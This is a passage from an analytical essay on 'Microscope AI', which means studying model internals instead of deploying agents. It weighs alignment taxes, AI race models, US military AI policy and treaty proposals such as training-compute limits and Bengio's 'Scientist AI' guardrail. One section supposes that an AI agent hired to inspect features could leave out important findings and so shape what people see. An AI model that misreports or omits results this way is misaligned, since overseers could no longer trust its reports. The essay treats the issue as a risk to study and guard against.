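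Learning from models works better for facts than for skill. If fragment length does change in Alzheimer's disease, that fact is useful without the rest of Pleiades. AlphaZero's strength comes from weighing a vast number of considerations in every position, and a grandmaster who learns three or four of its concepts gets only a small part of that strength. The skeptics' case is therefore stronger when people want to match what a model can do than when they want to know something it has learned about the world.

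### Asking the model, or sending an agent to look

Asking a capable language model what it knows is easier than spending months studying its internals. The model can answer in seconds, adapt an explanation to the reader and respond to follow-up questions, so for most purposes no one would choose the slower method. But asking means using the model as an oracle instead of a microscope, and people lose the protection of choosing where to look. A fluent explanation may also not match what the model computes.

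Many of the models scientists could learn the most from can't answer questions in words. Pleiades processes DNA, and AlphaZero produces moves and evaluations. People can still probe these models, as a chess player does by trying a move and seeing the reply. Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters do this while they learn. This works in chess because the player knows which moves are worth trying. Inspection has the clearest advantage when people don't know what to try, such as when they're looking for an unknown sign of disease.

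AI can also inspect models, as Glyph does when it interprets features. Holland and colleagues had an AI agent search 342,647 medical papers for known markers to compare with the features. At one minute per paper, this would take a person nearly three years of full-time work. The researchers have since released an interface that lets AI agents explore the features and test hypotheses.

Automating Microscope AI makes it faster but reintroduces the agents it was meant to avoid. An agent that chooses which features to investigate and how to describe them controls what people see, and it might leave out something important. If it can understand a stronger model and draw useful conclusions, its owner will be tempted to let it act on those conclusions too. Hubinger hopes that AI assistance could make alien concepts readable, but developers would likewise need to trust the assistant before they could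 use it to inspect anything else.

The danger is smaller if people can check the agent's findings without trusting it. When Holland and colleagues tested associations at other hospitals, the results didn't depend on who or what had proposed the associations. Such tests can expose false findings, but not true ones that the agent failed to mention. Developers could reduce the risk of omissions by using several separate inspectors, or by limiting each agent to a narrow task such as labeling features.

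Agents may also need microscope AI, because an agent that searches medical records for new associations is normally limited to categories people have already defined, such as diagnosis codes. In Holland and colleagues' comparison, diagnosis codes produced more associations overall, but those based on Glyph features held up more often in new patients. At the second site, 74% of the Glyph associations held up, compared with 64% of those based on codes. A company that builds research agents would therefore have its own reasons to invest in interpretability, and it wouldn't have to wait for people to understand the results.

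### When is human learning the slowest step?

Proof checkers are programs that verify every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Once a checker accepts an AI system's proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem before any of them has followed the argument. They will still want to understand it, because the ideas in a proof often help with other problems, but another AI system can use the theorem immediately. As AI overtakes people in more of mathematics, anyone who insists on understanding each result before using it will fall behind.

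Chess is similar, since a player who only wants the best move can copy the computer's. In both cases people can quickly tell whether the AI's output is good, so a competitor can save time by using it without learning what the AI knows.

In medicine, no program can confirm that short DNA fragments are a sign of Alzheimer's disease or that I87 represents a real condition. Goodfire says tests in larger groups of patients are underway. Holland and colleagues say stronger evidence would require prospective studies, which follow new patients over time. The diagnoses they tried to predict came one to four years after a scan, so such a study could take as long. That would give doctors plenty of time to learn about the findings, and an agent that had made the same discovery would have to wait as long for confirmation.

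## Could Microscope AI matter even if agents win the market?

Microscope AI has a chance in fields such as medicine because results there take a long time to confirm, but most commercial work has no such delay. A developer who chooses Microscope AI for that work will have to accept an alignment tax and may lose the market. Society might still want someone to accept it, and some uses of Microscope AI don't depend on winning customers.

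### What a developer can afford to give up

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divides alignment taxes by what the developer gives up. A performance tax means the finished system does its job less well. A development tax is the extra money and labor needed to build it, and a time-to-deployment tax is the extra time before anyone can use it.

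Leike measures performance taxes in computing power. If a safer model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100%. He thinks even 10% might be too much in a market where customers can easily switch. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and those two became more widely used. Leike notes that the products differed in other ways too.

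The other taxes can be easier to bear. Leike guesses that InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger. The process took OpenAI about nine months the first time and about three once it could reuse its code and data. Most customers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so in that respect the tax was negative.

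Microscope AI could only partly follow this pattern. Developers could reuse their interpretability tools, but researchers would still have to inspect each new model. Better tools also don't help with a job that requires the system to act.

A hypothetical example shows why a developer and the rest of society might disagree about whether a microscope's lower risk justifies its lower value. Suppose an agent is worth 100 to its developer and a microscope is worth 60. The agent has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and the microscope has a 1% chance. A disaster would cost the developer 500 and society as a whole 5,000.

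| | Agent | Microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nothing goes wrong | 100 | 60 |
| Developer's expected loss from disaster | 25 | 5 |
| Expected result for the developer | 75 | 55 |
| Society's expected loss from disaster | 250 | 50 |
| Expected result for society | −150 | 10 |

Building the microscope would save the developer 20 but lose it 40, so the developer builds the agent. Society would prefer the microscope, which would save it 200. The developer would build the microscope only if a disaster cost it more than 1,000. Legislators could try to raise that cost by making developers pay for harm to others, but a company can't pay out more than it owns.

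Competition makes restraint less useful and increases what a developer gives up by choosing it. If a rival will build the agent anyway, society still faces the 5% risk, and the careful developer has given up 40 for very little benefit. The length of the delay also matters, since a developer with a six-month lead would still be ahead after a three-month delay but behind after a nine-month one.

### How a race changes the choice

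*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams share a level of enmity, e. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, while at e = 1 they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

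When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, n teams settle on

s = μ/(en),

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Take μ = 1, which means that the weakest possible team could draw level with the strongest by dropping all its precautions. Two teams with e = 1 choose s = 1/2, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams the risk is 80%. If there are only two teams and they halve their enmity, both take full precautions.

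If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Below that maximum, a leader with half the lead takes half the precautions. Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 will be 1/3 apart on average, which makes the average risk about 67%, higher than when they knew nothing. If the precaution is to stay with Microscope AI, this suggests a leader will do so less as its rivals catch up. The model assumes the first AI decides everything, so it fits a race for military dominance better than a market in which many companies sell similar products.

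In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about information. In their model, two firms advance a dangerous technology, and each decides when to stop. If each can immediately see the other stop, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain threshold, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once, so they can't respond this way.

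In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can still race until disaster if news arrives slowly or trust is low. The economists quote Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

In their model, the danger comes from developing the technology, regardless of how people use it. If the same is true of AI, using an equally advanced AI system as a microscope removes little of the danger. Microscope AI helps more if most of the danger comes from training systems to act and then letting them act.

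Researchers also disagree about whether states should want to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which coming second is so bad that players deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe might be. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), racing isn't in a state's own interest, because the benefits may be smaller than they appear and racing makes opponents more likely to race.

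### Military pressure

The US military's official view is that it is in a race. In a strategy memo dated January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo doesn't define alignment, so the word may not have its technical meaning here.

One of the memo's seven leading projects would develop agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." (The kill chain runs from identifying a target to attacking it.) Another would develop agents for office work. The memo also directs officials to give the military the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That would leave researchers little time to study a model's internals before soldiers began using it.

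The pressure continued through the year. In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). A November 30 memo, described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), calls for a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027.

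American policy requires some human involvement. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomous weapons, says designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says no single level fits every situation. The directive also exempts cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and everything that isn't a weapon, so it probably doesn't cover most of the agents in the 2026 strategy.

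Critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September that even when a person must approve an attack, the approval may not mean much if there is no time to check the target, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

Australia faces a similar problem. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares Australia's allies' rules on AI targeting and offers five draft procedures for military units, because the formal doctrine process hasn't yet released any. This shows an ally trying to keep its procedures up to date, but it is little evidence of how fast America's rivals are moving. Their actual speed may not matter to the pressure, since a government that believes its rivals are racing has the same reason to hurry whether or not they are.

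### Reasons to build microscopes anyway

Some important decisions come up rarely enough to leave time for human judgment. Hubinger's examples in 2020 were running a company and doing AI research. He thought customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, since people may find it easier to negotiate with one. For routine decisions and motor control, however, he thought Microscope AI might at best teach people how to build other systems safely. AI research has since become a weaker example, because much of it involves writing and testing code, which laboratories increasingly leave to AI.

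According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, if interpretability tools were very good and the largest AI coalition had a strong lead, the coalition might be able to stay with microscopes for quite some time. It could use that time to learn how to align agents or to gain a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to settle the competition.

Current leads may be too short for this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years. OpenAI's first attempt at training GPT-3 to follow instructions took longer than six months, and that was a much easier problem than aligning powerful agents. Trying to gain a decisive advantage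 could also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival's project that threatens to dominate them.

People could also use what they learn from microscopes to make other AI systems safer. This work wouldn't have to compete in a market, so Leike thinks a much larger performance tax would be acceptable. If safety research for a new model would normally cost 1% as much as developing the model, a 1,000% tax would raise this to 11%, which a developer might still be willing to pay. Delay would still be a problem, because safety research has to keep up with the models it is meant to protect people from.

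The same knowledge could help rivals build better agents. Olah accepts that interpretability probably speeds up AI progress, but he is willing to bet that the benefits will outweigh the harm. He reasons that if engineers can design better models by understanding them than by automated trial and error, progress will accelerate, but the field will also move toward methods that make models safer. If understanding doesn't help design, interpretability won't speed up progress, and developers can still use it to check their models. The bet looks worse if rivals use the published design improvements and skip the checks. Keeping the findings secret would slow rivals down, but it would also keep safety knowledge from developers who need it.

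Scientific findings from Microscope AI may be worth having whether or not agents win the market. If larger studies confirm that short DNA fragments are a sign of Alzheimer's disease, doctors will be able to test for them even if every company sells agents. This is a good reason to fund Microscope AI, but not a reason to stop building agents. A laboratory could do both, and the medical benefits wouldn't change the risk from its agents.

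### Could rules remove the pressure?

If no one could sell general agents, a developer would lose much less by choosing to build Microscope AI. The physicist Max Tegmark proposes something close to this in *The Hopium Wars*. He wants countries to develop "tool AI" as fast as they like, subject to national safety standards, while holding back AGI until its developers can show they can control it. He compares this to drug approval and suggests AGI should need numerical safety guarantees, like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Tegmark argues that each country would adopt the rules out of self-interest, because an AGI that escapes control would harm the country that built it as much as it would harm that country's rivals.

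Tegmark uses "tool AI" to mean controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. This includes self-driving cars and today's military AI, which Karnofsky would have called agents when they act on their own. Anthony Aguirre, another physicist, makes a similar distinction in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would build AI tools instead. Under either plan, Microscope AI would still have to compete with narrow agents and chatbots that give quick answers.

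Lawmakers haven't gone nearly that far. The clearest limit on autonomy proposed in 2026 is in a US defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. Other autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene and records of how they selected targets. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still calling for robust guardrails in the legislation. Even if the bill passes as drafted, it won't limit the agents that companies sell to one another.

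Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, propose a much stricter international agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anyone with more than 16 H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

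This agreement would limit the scale of training for all models, including predictive models meant only for inspection. People could keep using existing agents and developing small scientific models, but no one could train a new agent or microscope above the limit.

A ban only on agents would be fairer to Microscope AI but much harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for large collections of chips, but they can't tell by counting chips whether researchers are only studying a model or a company is using it to run a business. A company could also pass an inspection and break the rule hours later by connecting its model to other software. Scher and colleagues focus on training partly because controlling how people use a finished model would require more invasive monitoring.

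Training limits also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers could train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which the researchers say is normally a bad idea but is necessary here.

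A country could also break the agreement openly. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that left might be able to train a dangerous model before the others could stop it. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve useful AI, and would respond with diplomacy, sanctions and, if necessary, other measures to disrupt the project. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and other steps to build trust.

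Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the early stages could be difficult, because when firms have a moderate amount of trust, detecting a rival's decision somewhat faster can make each firm wait for the other to stop first. Only much faster detection makes stopping safe again. The model has just two firms, so it illustrates a risk of partial transparency but doesn't predict how a treaty among many countries would work.

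Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could restrain states without a treaty. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object that this works only while countries can see and sabotage one another's projects, which may become harder if training needs fewer chips. Even if the threat restrains states, it might not help Microscope AI, because training a huge predictive model for inspection looks much like training one that will become an agent from the outside, so a rival might sabotage both.

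In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", which would not require everyone to give up agents. One part of the system generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Because people get answers from it, Scientist AI is an oracle and not a microscope, so it would be quicker to use than Microscope AI but would require more trust.

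Scientist AI could help with research or act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. A company could then keep its agent and add only the checks, which would probably put it at much less of a disadvantage than giving up agents. But the guardrail would have to interpret the agent's plans well enough to detect a harmful one, and rivals could still save time and money by leaving it out.
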